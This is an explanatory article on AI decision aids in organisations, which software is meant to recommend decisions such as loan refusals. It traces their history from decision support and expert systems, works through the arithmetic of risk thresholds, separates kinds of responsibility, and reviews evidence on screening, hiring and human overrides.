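# AI decision aids in organisations and the problem of who is responsible

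## What an AI decision aid is and how it differs from other software

An AI decision aid is software that uses a learned or statistical model to recommend a decision to a person on a particular case, such as rejecting a loan, interviewing a candidate or cancelling a card. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) lists hiring, credit, welfare, policing and sentencing among the fields that use algorithmic decision support. In many of these workplaces, the employee who receives the recommendation keeps final responsibility for the decision, although she had no say in adopting the software. Philosophers, lawyers and management researchers study these aids largely because a recommendation can settle a decision in practice while the employee still has to answer for the outcome.

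### One loan application, handled three ways

A customer asks a bank for 10,000 to repair a roof, and a loan officer has to say yes or no.

The officer types the customer's income, existing debts and the interest rate into a spreadsheet, which calculates the monthly payment and the share of income it would take up. She could do this arithmetic on paper, and she still has to judge whether 35% of income is too much.

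To get a risk score, a loan officer sends the application to a model that the bank has fitted to its earlier loans, and the screen shows a 12% chance of default. She could not have worked out this figure by hand, but she still has to decide whether 12% is too risky for this bank and this customer.

When the aid recommends a decision, the screen shows the word "Reject". The model behind it may be the same one, and the 12% may or may not appear underneath. The difference is that, before the officer opened the file, somebody had decided how much risk is too much.

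Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, takes the terms for this difference from business analytics. A descriptive aid provides or predicts facts, as the risk score does, and a prescriptive aid recommends what to do. An AI decision aid in the strict sense is a prescriptive aid. Descriptive aids are still relevant, because a bank can turn a score into a recommendation without changing the software, simply by telling its officers to refuse everyone above 10%.

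It also matters whether a person reads an output as evidence or as an instruction. Zeiser gives the example of a model that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous. A doctor who treats the output as evidence forms a belief about the mole, then decides whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone based on the patient's circumstances. If the doctor instead reads the output as an instruction to operate, they have left the whole decision to the software.

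A substitutive system makes a decision that the employee can neither change nor reject, though she still deals with the case. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, interviewed 53 employees and managers of a large bank, and 11 people at its software supplier, about one such system, which they gave the pseudonym CleverLoan. The supplier had first provided a tool whose recommendations the bank's loan consultants could change or ignore. The 2017 version approves or refuses private loans of up to 100,000 dollars on its own, sets the terms, and adjusts its lending criteria as customers' behaviour and the market change. The consultant enters the customer's details and tells the customer the result.

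Strictly speaking, a substitutive system is not an aid, because it makes the decision instead of helping someone make it. It belongs in the same discussion because this bank's use of an aid led to it, and because a customer may not notice whether a consultant has followed a recommendation or is passing on the system's decision.

### From decision support to drafted recommendations

The idea of helping managers decide without deciding for them goes back at least to the early 1970s. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, Gorry and Morton (1971) sorted a firm's decisions by how far anyone could write down a procedure for making them. They used the organisational theorist Herbert Simon's division of problem solving into three phases: intelligence (noticing that something calls for a decision), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice (picking one). A decision is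 structured if rules can handle all three phases, semi-structured if one or two still need judgement, and unstructured if all three do. Their usual example of a structured decision is reordering stock, where a formula sets the size of the order and the order goes out when the quantity on the shelf falls below a set level.

Gorry and Morton saw the greatest promise for interactive computing in semi-structured decisions, where the machine could do part of the work and the manager the rest. They also observed that the line between structured and unstructured decisions moves. Once people understand a decision well enough to model it, the organisation can leave it to the system. Stock reordering, for example, had once occupied well-paid middle managers. Gorry and Morton did not think managers would lose by this, because they expected ten other problems to be waiting for each one solved.

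In *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, Scott Morton (1978) regarded the difference between making decisions and supporting them as a key concept for the whole field. He used the name decision support system for software aimed at semi-structured decisions, where a person and a machine together do better than either alone. He illustrated the idea with chess. No program of the time could seriously trouble a good player, so he imagined one that would help the player instead. In the opening, it would supply great moves from past games. In the middle game, it would only point out obvious moves and pitfalls and respond to the player's own ideas, and it would then take over the endgame by exhaustive search. In business, the manager would similarly stay in place and could override the system's proposals.

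Scott Morton also listed decisions that computers were already making outright, including refinery scheduling, personnel assignments and, in large companies with fast-moving business, whether to extend credit to a customer for a particular purchase. Credit decisions were therefore partly automated before the next generation of software turned them into decisions that people made with a computer's advice, so the change has not always been from advice to control.

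That next generation consisted of expert systems, programs that use a large set of if-then rules, taken from experienced specialists, to assess the facts of a case. *ANALYST* (Hutson, 1989) describes one that GMAC, the finance arm of General Motors, installed in 230 branches to advise credit analysts on the financing of car dealers' stock. The system moved from numbers to advice step by step. For example, a 73-day supply of used cars counts as an overstock under one rule. Under another, an overstock means that the dealer has too much money tied up in used cars, which also puts GMAC at risk. The matching strategy is to liquidate the stock, and the specific advice is to sell wholesalers the cars that have stood for more than thirty days. GMAC's own staff wrote layered explanations to accompany the questions and conclusions, so that both novices and veterans could use them. The analyst's recommendation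 then went to management, which could adopt or change it.

American Express built similar software for its card accounts. Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson (1992) report in *The Credit Assistant* that the system went into use across the United States in December 1991. When an analyst opened a doubtful account, the program selected the relevant facts and recommended an action, ranging from another look in some weeks to cancelling the card. If the number of cases rose unexpectedly, a manager could use a control panel to let the program resolve certain cases without an analyst. The program then became the decision maker for those cases.

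The company's older Authorizer's Assistant, which handled unusual card purchases, also settled some charges automatically and passed the others to an employee with a recommendation. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* simplified this for the public, saying that "the computer will decide" whether to allow the purchase of a 5,000-dollar rug. That was accurate only for the charges the program settled automatically.

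An expert system applies rules that a person has stated. In a learned model, an algorithm derives the rules, or numbers that serve as rules, from records of past cases. Lenders used statistical methods of this sort well before the present interest in AI. Tamai and Fujita (1989), in *Development of an expert system for credit card application assessment*, refer to credit scoring as already widely used, and they combined the two approaches by using an algorithm to generate their expert system's decision tree. The records have since grown, and many models have become so complex that hardly anyone can tell by inspecting them why one applicant scores higher than another.

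The newest decision aids use a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write answers in ordinary prose. Given the application, the bank statements and the lending policy, the model can draft a recommendation with reasons, much like the memo an officer would otherwise write. An employee who receives only a risk score has to supply the arguments herself, but she can simply sign a draft that already contains them. The drafted reasons may not describe what in the model's computation led to the recommendation. A sentence such as "on balance, decline" also does not contain a tested probability or a stated limit on risk, so a bank that wants these has to produce them separately.

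### The IBM page of 1979

People who write about AI decision aids often quote a page from an IBM training course that appears to rule out such systems altogether. It says that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, gathered what is known about the origin of that statement. A Twitter user called bumblebike seems to have been the first to share the image online, in February 2017, and said it came from internal training in 1979. Someone had found the page among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. Jonty Wareing wrote to the IBM Corporate Archives, where an archivist searched several times without finding the presentation. Branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive.

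The attribution therefore depends on one image and the word of the person who posted it. This does not prove forgery, since a handout from a branch office would probably leave about as little trace. But it is weak evidence for citing the sentence as IBM's policy, as people often do. The year 1979 is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it from a second source.

A better-documented warning came fifteen years before the IBM page. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) describes an article in which the journalist Gilbert Burck told businesses not to "abdicate responsibility" to the neat and consistent judgements of computers. His concern was commercial, because he thought a company that did so would be vulnerable to clever competitors. The IBM page is about who could be held accountable.

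As an argument the IBM page has a gap in it. From the premise that nobody can hold a computer accountable, nothing follows about who may decide, unless one adds a further premise:

1. Nobody can hold a computer accountable.
2. Only someone whom others can hold accountable may make a management decision.
3. Therefore a computer may not make a management decision.

The second premise is a rule about how to run an organisation, and an organisation can comply with it, at least outwardly, by having a person sign. An AI decision aid fits the rule because the software recommends and an employee decides. The page does not cover whether the signature is enough to satisfy the rule's purpose.

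The word "management" may also have had a narrower meaning than present-day readers assume. Scott Morton's paper, from about the same time, used an accepted division of a firm's decisions into strategic planning, management control and operational control. He found very few systems that made decisions in the first two categories, but almost every firm had some example in operational control, which included credit checks. If the training page was written with the same division in mind, it never forbade a computer to refuse a loan.

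### From past cases to a recommendation

The process that puts the word "Reject" on the loan officer's screen begins long before the customer applies. The bank first collects its past loans and records what it knew about each applicant at the time and how the loan turned out. CleverLoan, for instance, uses age, marital status, income, place of residence and assets, and checks external databases for evidence of creditworthiness. These records contain outcomes only for people who received loans, so the bank doesn't know how the applicants it refused would have behaved.

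Next the designers choose a target, which is what the model will predict. "Default" could mean one missed payment, three months of arrears, or an eventual loss to the bank, so whether a customer who pays late but in full has defaulted depends on the definition. The designers could instead predict what experienced staff would have decided. Zeiser describes a system for breast cancer treatment that does this. A neural network, trained on physicians' past decisions, gives a probability for each possible therapy, and the system's developers suggest that physicians can read these probabilities as recommendation scores. A bank that copied this approach would predict whether its officers would have approved a customer, based on their past decisions about similar customers. That is easier to answer from the files than whether the customer will repay, but any harshness or favouritism in the old decisions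 would pass into the new recommendations.

Then comes the model. In a common and fairly simple version, logistic regression, the software multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here the x's are the facts (income, existing debt and so on) and the w's are the weights. A fitting procedure, not a person, sets the weights by searching for those that make the probabilities agree as closely as possible with the repayments and defaults in the records. If the sum for the applicant with the leaking roof is −1.99, the formula gives p = 0.12. More complex models replace the sum with a much longer calculation, but the loan officer still gets the same kind of number.

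The 12% applies to a group. If the model is well calibrated, about 12 of every 100 applicants with this score will default, but nobody can tell from the score whether this customer will be one of them.

A probability is not yet a recommendation. To get from one to the other the bank needs a decision threshold, a level of risk above which the aid advises refusal. Zeiser mentions that designers can attach a suggested course of action to every prediction, and a threshold is the simplest way to do it. A bank that wants the highest expected return can derive its threshold from two amounts. Let G be its gain on a loan that the customer repays and L its loss on a loan that ends in default. Refusal brings in nothing and costs nothing. Approval brings G with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so the bank should approve if

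(1 − p)G > pL.

Multiplying out the left side gives G − pG > pL, hence G > p(G + L), and therefore

p < G / (G + L).

Suppose the bank earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default. The threshold is 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%. An applicant with a 12% chance of default is above it. Approving the loan would have an expected value of 0.88 × 1,000 − 0.12 × 9,000 = 880 − 1,080 = −200, so the screen shows "Reject".

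If the bank values a repaid loan at 2,000, because satisfied borrowers tend to return for a mortgage, the threshold rises to 2,000 / 11,000, or 18.2%. For the same applicant, the expected value is 0.88 × 2,000 − 0.12 × 9,000 = 1,760 − 1,080 = +680, and the screen shows "Approve". The customer's finances and the prediction are the same as before, so the decision depended on the value that somebody at the bank had earlier assigned to a repaid loan.

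Some of what goes into G and L is ordinary fact. How much the bank recovers from a defaulting customer is something it can look up. Other parts depend on what the bank has decided to care about. The derivation assumed, for example, that refusal costs nothing, which is false for the customer who would have repaid and now has a leaking roof. If the bank counts each refusal of this sort as a harm worth C, refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and the condition for approval becomes

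(1 − p)(G + C) > pL.

With G and C both at 1,000, the threshold is again 18.2% and the applicant gets the loan. A bank can reach the same recommendation because it wants future mortgages or because it is concerned for people it wrongly turns away. An officer who sees only the word "Approve" could not tell which reason the bank had, or whether it had thought about the question at all.

An organisation can set two thresholds, so that the software decides the clear cases and a person reviews those in between. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at American Express*, a market-research profile and so not the strongest source, says that a strategy department at the card company sets the thresholds for sending suspicious transactions to human reviewers. The department weighs the probability of fraud against the customer's experience. By this account, building the fraud model, setting the thresholds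 and reviewing the cases are separate jobs done by different people.

The display comes last. The bank can show the officer the number alone, the number with the threshold beside it, a recommendation with reasons, or only a verdict. The same calculation can be used in a descriptive aid, a prescriptive aid or a substitutive system, and often only the display determines which of these the model becomes part of. The display also affects how the officer can disagree with the system. Zeiser reports a distinction, due to Baum and colleagues, between disagreeing with a system about the facts and disagreeing about which reasons count. An officer may think that 12% is too high because she knows the customer has a second job that is missing from the file. Or she may accept the 12% but think that the bank should take more risk on repairs to a family home. If the screen shows only "Reject", she cannot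 tell which of these objections would be relevant.

### What sets these aids apart

The most visible difference from other software is the question its output answers. The officer can use a spreadsheet to work out what the monthly payment would be and a database to look up what the customer already owes. Payroll software carries out an instruction that somebody has given. A prescriptive aid answers the question Zeiser phrases as "What should I do?", which the organisation employs the officer to answer.

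Another difference is where the rules come from. The GMAC analyst who doubted a recommendation could in principle trace it to the 73-day supply of cars and to a rule that a colleague had written. In a learned model, the analyst would instead find one weight or a very large number of them, set to whatever values fitted the records. Strich and colleagues include this difference in their argument that AI systems at work go beyond earlier automation. They argue that such systems can take over a whole work process rather than single tasks, can remove the employee's means of intervening, and learn, which makes their outputs harder to predict. Employees also often cannot see how the systems work. A given aid may have only some of these features. For example, the recommending tool that the bank used before CleverLoan left its consultants every means of intervening.

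Opacity can come from secrecy as well as from complex mathematics. CleverLoan's decision algorithms are comprehensible and open to verification, as European law requires, but the loan consultants have no insight into them because the supplier doesn't share them with anyone at the bank, including managers. A logistic regression with ten weights would be just as opaque to a consultant who was not allowed to see it. Better techniques for explaining complex models would not help the consultants at this bank, but a different contract with the supplier might.

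The aids also contain value judgements. The clearest is the choice of threshold, but choosing the target, the records to use and the errors to tolerate involved value judgements too. Zeiser argues that the same is true of descriptive aids. A model that labels a mole "potentially cancerous" needs a threshold, and a sensible threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a cancer compared with alarming a healthy patient. Zeiser also cites Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial software for classifying gender made far more errors on darker faces than on lighter ones, and most of all on the faces of darker-skinned women. Such disparities can arise without anyone intending them, but correcting them means deciding what a fair collection of faces would look like, and therefore taking a position on what fairness requires.

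Conventional software also contains value judgements. The standard formula for reordering stock balances the cost of holding goods against the cost of placing orders, and somebody has to decide how heavily to count the money tied up on the shelves. Zeiser concedes that philosophers have long regarded technology in general as value-laden. The difference between such a formula and a learned aid is partly one of degree. The costs in the formula are named quantities that a manager can find and change, and they concern spare parts. In a learned aid, comparable judgements are spread across the choice of data, target, model and threshold. Different people made them at different times, often without writing them down, and they affect whether somebody gets a loan or a job. Zeiser also claims that these hidden judgements make a decision less the employee's own, but that claim needs an argument about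 responsibility in addition to these facts about software.

### Words for responsibility and authority

If the customer with the leaking roof complains, "who is responsible?" can mean several things, and the answers need not name the same person.

To be accountable for an outcome is to be open to demands to explain it and to blame or sanction for it. Adensamer and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a head of department. The forum can require an explanation, and the actor may face consequences. Philosophers usually add that it is fair to hold someone accountable only if she knew what she was doing and had control over it, conditions that Zeiser takes from Gary Watson.

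Answerability is the ability to explain and justify a decision to others. The loan officer is answerable for the refusal if she can say why 12% was too much, not just that the system advised it.

A decision is attributable to someone, in the sense of being their own, when it reflects their value judgements. A lenient judge's lenient sentences are attributable to her. If an officer's refusal followed from a threshold she did not know about, it reflects somebody's judgement about risk, but not obviously hers.

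Zeiser defends the distinction between the three kinds of responsibility with cases in which a person bears one kind but not another. A manager may take the blame for a decision that an employee made. An employee who relied on an opaque system may be unable to justify the result and still deserve blame for carelessness. The philosopher Angela Smith rejects the division and holds that answerability is the only real kind of responsibility. Writers on public administration often treat answerability as part of accountability, because a forum that can impose sanctions normally asks for reasons first.

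In organisations, "responsibility" can also mean, more narrowly, a task that someone has a duty to perform. Adensamer and colleagues take from a literature review the point that a manager can usually delegate responsibility in this sense, while accountability that comes from law or the organisation's own rules mostly stays where it is. A bank can assign an officer to check the aid's recommendations, but it remains accountable to its regulator for the loans.

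Formal authority is the right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over its outcome. The two often go together. The loan consultants in the study by Strich and colleagues had both when they managed loan applications from beginning to end, but CleverLoan left them with neither for small private loans. An officer who may override the aid but lacks the time and information to do so keeps her formal authority but loses much of her real authority. Someone who sets the value of a repaid loan at 2,000 rather than 1,000 may never have had the right to approve an application, but has real authority over all applications with an estimated default risk between 10% and 18.2%.

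## What decision aids are supposed to gain, and what has been measured

A bank that gives its loan officers an AI decision aid usually hopes they will use more information, give similar customers the same answer, make more decisions per day and do less routine work. The people who promise these gains have different interests, and most studies have measured only some of the gains.

### The expected gains

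Decision aids are supposed to use more information than a person can. Herbert Simon argued that people in organisations try to decide rationally but know only some of the facts, can consider only a few options and have little time, so they settle for one that is good enough. He called this bounded rationality. An officer who reads sixty pages of bank statements will remember the large items and the strange ones, while a model can weight every recorded payment. Adensamer and colleagues report, but doubt, a widespread belief that such systems decide more objectively because they process more data than a person could. *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, says AI can help executives with increasingly complex strategic choices. It also repeats a claim by Marc Benioff, the founder of Salesforce, that the company's AI program Einstein has reduced bias and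 office politics in its management meetings. Salesforce sells Einstein, and the article offers no measurement of the effect.

The claim about consistency is true of the software if nobody retrains the model and it doesn't choose its words partly at random, as language models usually do. The decisions people make with the software are less consistent. The same article describes a study in which 140 senior American executives read about the same investment and the same AI recommendation to make it. Their willingness to invest differed, and executives with some decision styles committed up to 18% more money than others. The choice was hypothetical, but there is no obvious reason why real money would make them agree. When employees do follow a system closely, they can repeat its errors across many decisions. Adensamer and colleagues call the prejudice of an individual decision maker "retail bias"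 and that of a system applied to everyone "wholesale bias".

Speed and volume matter mostly to employers. Adensamer and colleagues note that employees experience this benefit as a demand to decide faster and handle more cases, which leaves them less time for checking. The argument that AI relieves people of routine work appeals more to employees. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of breast X-rays a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, in programmes short of radiologists. Software that clears the easy images would let them concentrate on the others, although watching for its rare mistakes also takes work.

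### Three quantities

Tests of these gains can measure the accuracy of the system alone, the accuracy of employees using it, or the organisation's output, such as loans repaid per month. A supplier that tests its model on past cases measures only the system's accuracy, and improving that does not necessarily improve the other two.

Suppose an officer decides 100 loan applications with an old aid and 100 similar ones with a new aid, and the right answers later become known.

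| | Old aid | New aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 80 | 90 |
| Correct recommendations the officer accepts | 76 | 86 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations the officer corrects | 10 | 0 |
| Right decisions by the officer with the aid | 86 | 86 |

The new aid is right in ten more cases, but the officer's results are the same. The supplier removed errors she was already catching, such as an income with an extra zero, and left the ones she was missing. She still rejects four correct recommendations, so she now makes four fewer right decisions than the software would alone. With the old aid, she made six more.

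The bank's output may change anyway. If the new aid lets her decide 30 applications a day instead of 20, she makes about 26 right decisions a day, up from 17, and about four wrong ones, up from three. If she takes as long as before, the bank gains nothing from paying for a better model.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a program that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10. The newer version improved only on cancers that the screening programme was finding anyway. It gave the highest score to 93.5% of these, up from 87.1%. For cancers that came to light only after screening, the share was 44.5%, against 45.0% for the older version.

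People can follow advice without making measurably fewer errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports a comparison in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from the control group's.

### Breast screening in Sweden

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, ranks the favourable evidence from breast screening and colonoscopy among the strongest, because researchers have run randomised trials in both.

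In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the program scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings on the images. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

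*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group, or 6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000. The AI group had slightly more recalls for further examination (1,110 against 1,027), but the difference could be due to chance, and the false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

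Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to test whether the rate with AI support was at most 20% higher, and it met that standard because 1.18 is below 1.20. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the reduction may be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 with AI support against 93 without, but did not mention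 this uncertainty.

The result for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, is firmer:

AI support: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Double reading: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. About two thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional detections and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 were presumably cancers that the next round would have found, and catching them earlier is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell which are which.

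MASAI measured radiologists' accuracy with the system and one part of the organisation's output, readings per woman. It had no group in which the program decided alone. It also changed the division of work by giving second readings only to the images with the highest score, so the result can't be credited simply to better advice on each image. Gommers, quoted in AJMC, concludes only that the results may justify using AI to free radiologists for other clinical tasks.

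### AI interviews in hiring

Recent hiring trials have tested software that gathers information recruiters would otherwise lack. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied a program that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, asks follow-up questions and writes a report rating each skill.

In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw the report or to one who saw only the résumé and an automatic résumé score. A hiring manager who didn't know the assignment then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Among them, 46% of those shortlisted with the report passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The estimated difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true difference could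 plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points.

The second experiment put the interview into a live hiring process with 34,493 applicants. The difference among finalists was 20 points with a standard error of 11.8, which is too imprecise to rule out zero effect at the 95% confidence level.

The report clearly affected recruiters' choices by giving them information that the résumé did not contain. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their résumé but received the program's lowest rating for it. An independent expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96.1% of the program's classifications. Recruiters with the report also chose candidates with weaker résumé scores.

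About three quarters of the invited applicants did not complete the interview. The employer saves the cost of screening them, but every applicant who stays must spend at least half an hour on it. Aka and colleagues had no data on how the new employees performed, and they regard their results as the upper end of what such interviews can achieve, because junior technical applicants have short résumés that reveal little. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, which makes the interviewer.

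*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports on a larger experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that followed applicants for customer-service jobs further. The experiment randomly assigned 53,660 applications to a human or an AI interviewer, while human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Among hires with performance records, there was no meaningful difference in performance between the two groups. These are outputs of the organisation, which an employer cares about more than agreement between a recruiter and a model. However, neither hiring study tested a prescriptive aid.

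### When managers overrule a test

An aid may improve employees' decisions, but the organisation might do better still if employees could not override it. The best field evidence for this predates current AI. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier applicants' answers correlated with their later performance. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked.

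Retention was very important to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, having spent the first weeks in paid training. Locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare hires with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer.

The harder question is whether managers were right to overrule it. Hoffman and colleagues begin with a simple model in which a manager's payoff from hiring an applicant is

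U = (1 − k)a + kb.

Here a is the worker's value to the firm, b is anything else the manager likes about the applicant (including qualities he wrongly takes for signs of ability), and k is a number between 0 and 1 that measures his bias. The manager also has private information about a, for example from an interview. Good private information and strong bias both make him hire against the test more often, but the information improves his hires and the bias makes them worse. So if managers overrule the test mainly because they know more, those who do it often should have better hires, and if their hires are worse, bias or error must also be affecting their decisions.

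Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant and left one with a better test rating unhired (green was best, then yellow, then red). They divided the count by the maximum possible in that pool of applicants, so that a manager with few green applicants would not seem unusually prone to overriding the test. Their data from after the test was introduced cover 445 managers and about 91,000 hires.

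The more often managers overruled the test, the sooner their hires tended to leave. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter employment, after controlling for location, time and the make-up of the applicant pool. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test. The gain was about 26% (0.23 log points) at the average exception rate and about 9% (0.09 log points) at one standard deviation above it.

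Hoffman and colleagues checked whether these managers saw something in the yellow and red applicants that the test missed. They compared those hires with higher-rated applicants who were passed over at first and hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and that estimate was uncertain. The study also found no evidence that exceptions raised output per hour in the six firms with data on it, so the managers did not seem to be trading long service for fast work.

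This is a strong case against trusting every override, but it does not show that a firm should forbid them all. The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, and all of them were free to make some. A ban would also remove the good exceptions, and Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work in which the best policy can be to cap the number of exceptions. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The result still held when the researchers looked only at pools with enough green applicants to fill every job. The recruiters in these firms rarely supervised the people they hired, and the workers did one simple task alone. A manager choosing a colleague for complicated work may know more that matters, and will find out sooner if she was wrong.

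### Compared with the better of the two

MASAI and the hiring trials compared people who had an aid with people who did not. An organisation that could also let the system decide alone needs a stricter comparison, between people using the system and either people alone or the system alone, whichever does better.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people working with AI to people alone and AI alone, across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses the 370 resulting differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

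The losses came in tasks where people chose among fixed options, such as accepting or rejecting a case (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination gained on average (g = 0.19), though the effect was not reliably different from zero. Whether the person or the AI was better alone made an even larger difference. The combination beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

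In one experiment, the AI alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and people with the AI with 69%. The AI alone was also 73% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, but people alone reached 81%, and people with the AI reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Most of those systems were older models, so the result might not have held for newer ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, which includes language models, with an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18). This shortfall may be no larger than the −0.23 found in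 2024, since the intervals overlap widely and excluding eight outlying experiments reduces it to −0.20.

The newer result has several limitations. Only 54 of the experiments also measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the models are probably older than the ones organisations now buy. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any particular office.

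Some of that variation may be useful. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, which is consistent with weak evidence from three experiments in the 2024 analysis. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, though the 2024 analysis had found no such effect. Both findings are correlations across experiments that also differed in other ways.

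The meta-analyses are consistent with MASAI, because they also find that people improve with AI. But MASAI cannot show whether the program alone would have done better or worse than the radiologists who used it.

### When a combination can beat both

The arithmetic of the loan example applies generally. Let a be the share of cases in which the system alone is right, c the share of its errors that the employee corrects, and f the share of its correct recommendations that she turns into errors. Her accuracy with the system is

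T = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

She improves on the system (T > a) only if

(1 − a)c > af.

The old aid was right 80% of the time. The employee corrected half of its errors and wrongly overrode 5% of its correct answers, so her corrections raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and her mistaken overrides lowered it by 4. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, she improves accuracy only if the share of errors she corrects is more than nine times the share of correct answers she overrides. With one that is right 98% of the time, it must be more than 49 times. Improving an aid therefore makes it harder for the employee to add anything, even if her own judgement does not change.

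To correct errors without spoiling right answers, the employee needs information that the system lacks. With it, she can improve on even a well-calibrated model. Suppose 100 applicants like the one with the leaking roof each have a 12% risk of default. If the bank gains 1,000 from a repaid loan and loses 9,000 from a default, as before, the aid advises it to refuse them all. But the officer learns by telephone that 40 of them have a second job that is missing from the file, and only 2 of these 40 would default. If she approves the 40, the bank earns 38 × 1,000 − 2 × 9,000 = 20,000 instead of nothing.

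A second opinion based on the same file would not have helped in this way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that in research, human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same data and conventional assumptions.

The employee must also know when to rely on her own information. Suppose another officer approves 40 of the same 100 applicants because they made a good impression, which is unrelated to repayment. On average 4.8 of them will default, and the bank will lose 43,200 − 35,200 = 8,000. Hoffman and colleagues' managers had interviews and résumés to add to the test, so a lack of private information can't have been their only problem. People in the same job also differ in this skill. *Man and machine* cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

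*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a workplace that seems to have met both conditions. Teams of social workers had minutes to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In a trial with a sample of 4,681, the teams could consult a score for a randomly selected set of the reported families. The score showed, on a scale from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would later enter foster care. A model calculated it from records of the family's past contact with the authorities. The workers also had the new allegation, and they knew what the score was based on.

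Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children whose cases came with the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not just investigate the highest-scoring cases. Notes of their discussions suggest that the tool drew their attention to what had changed in a family. Simulations by Grimon and Mills indicate that the workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone, but law and practice ruled out an algorithm-only group, so nobody has observed this directly. The tool was descriptive rather than prescriptive.

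To find out whether its own officers meet these conditions, a bank has to compare their overrides with later results. It can't distinguish the officer who telephoned from the officer who went by impressions by counting overrides, since each overrode the aid 40 times. It will eventually be able to distinguish them by looking at repayments, but only for overrides that led to a loan.

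## How the decision moves from the employee to the system

An employee can correct an aid's errors only if she has some control over the outcome. She can lose that control while keeping the right to decide, sometimes without anyone in the organisation planning it.

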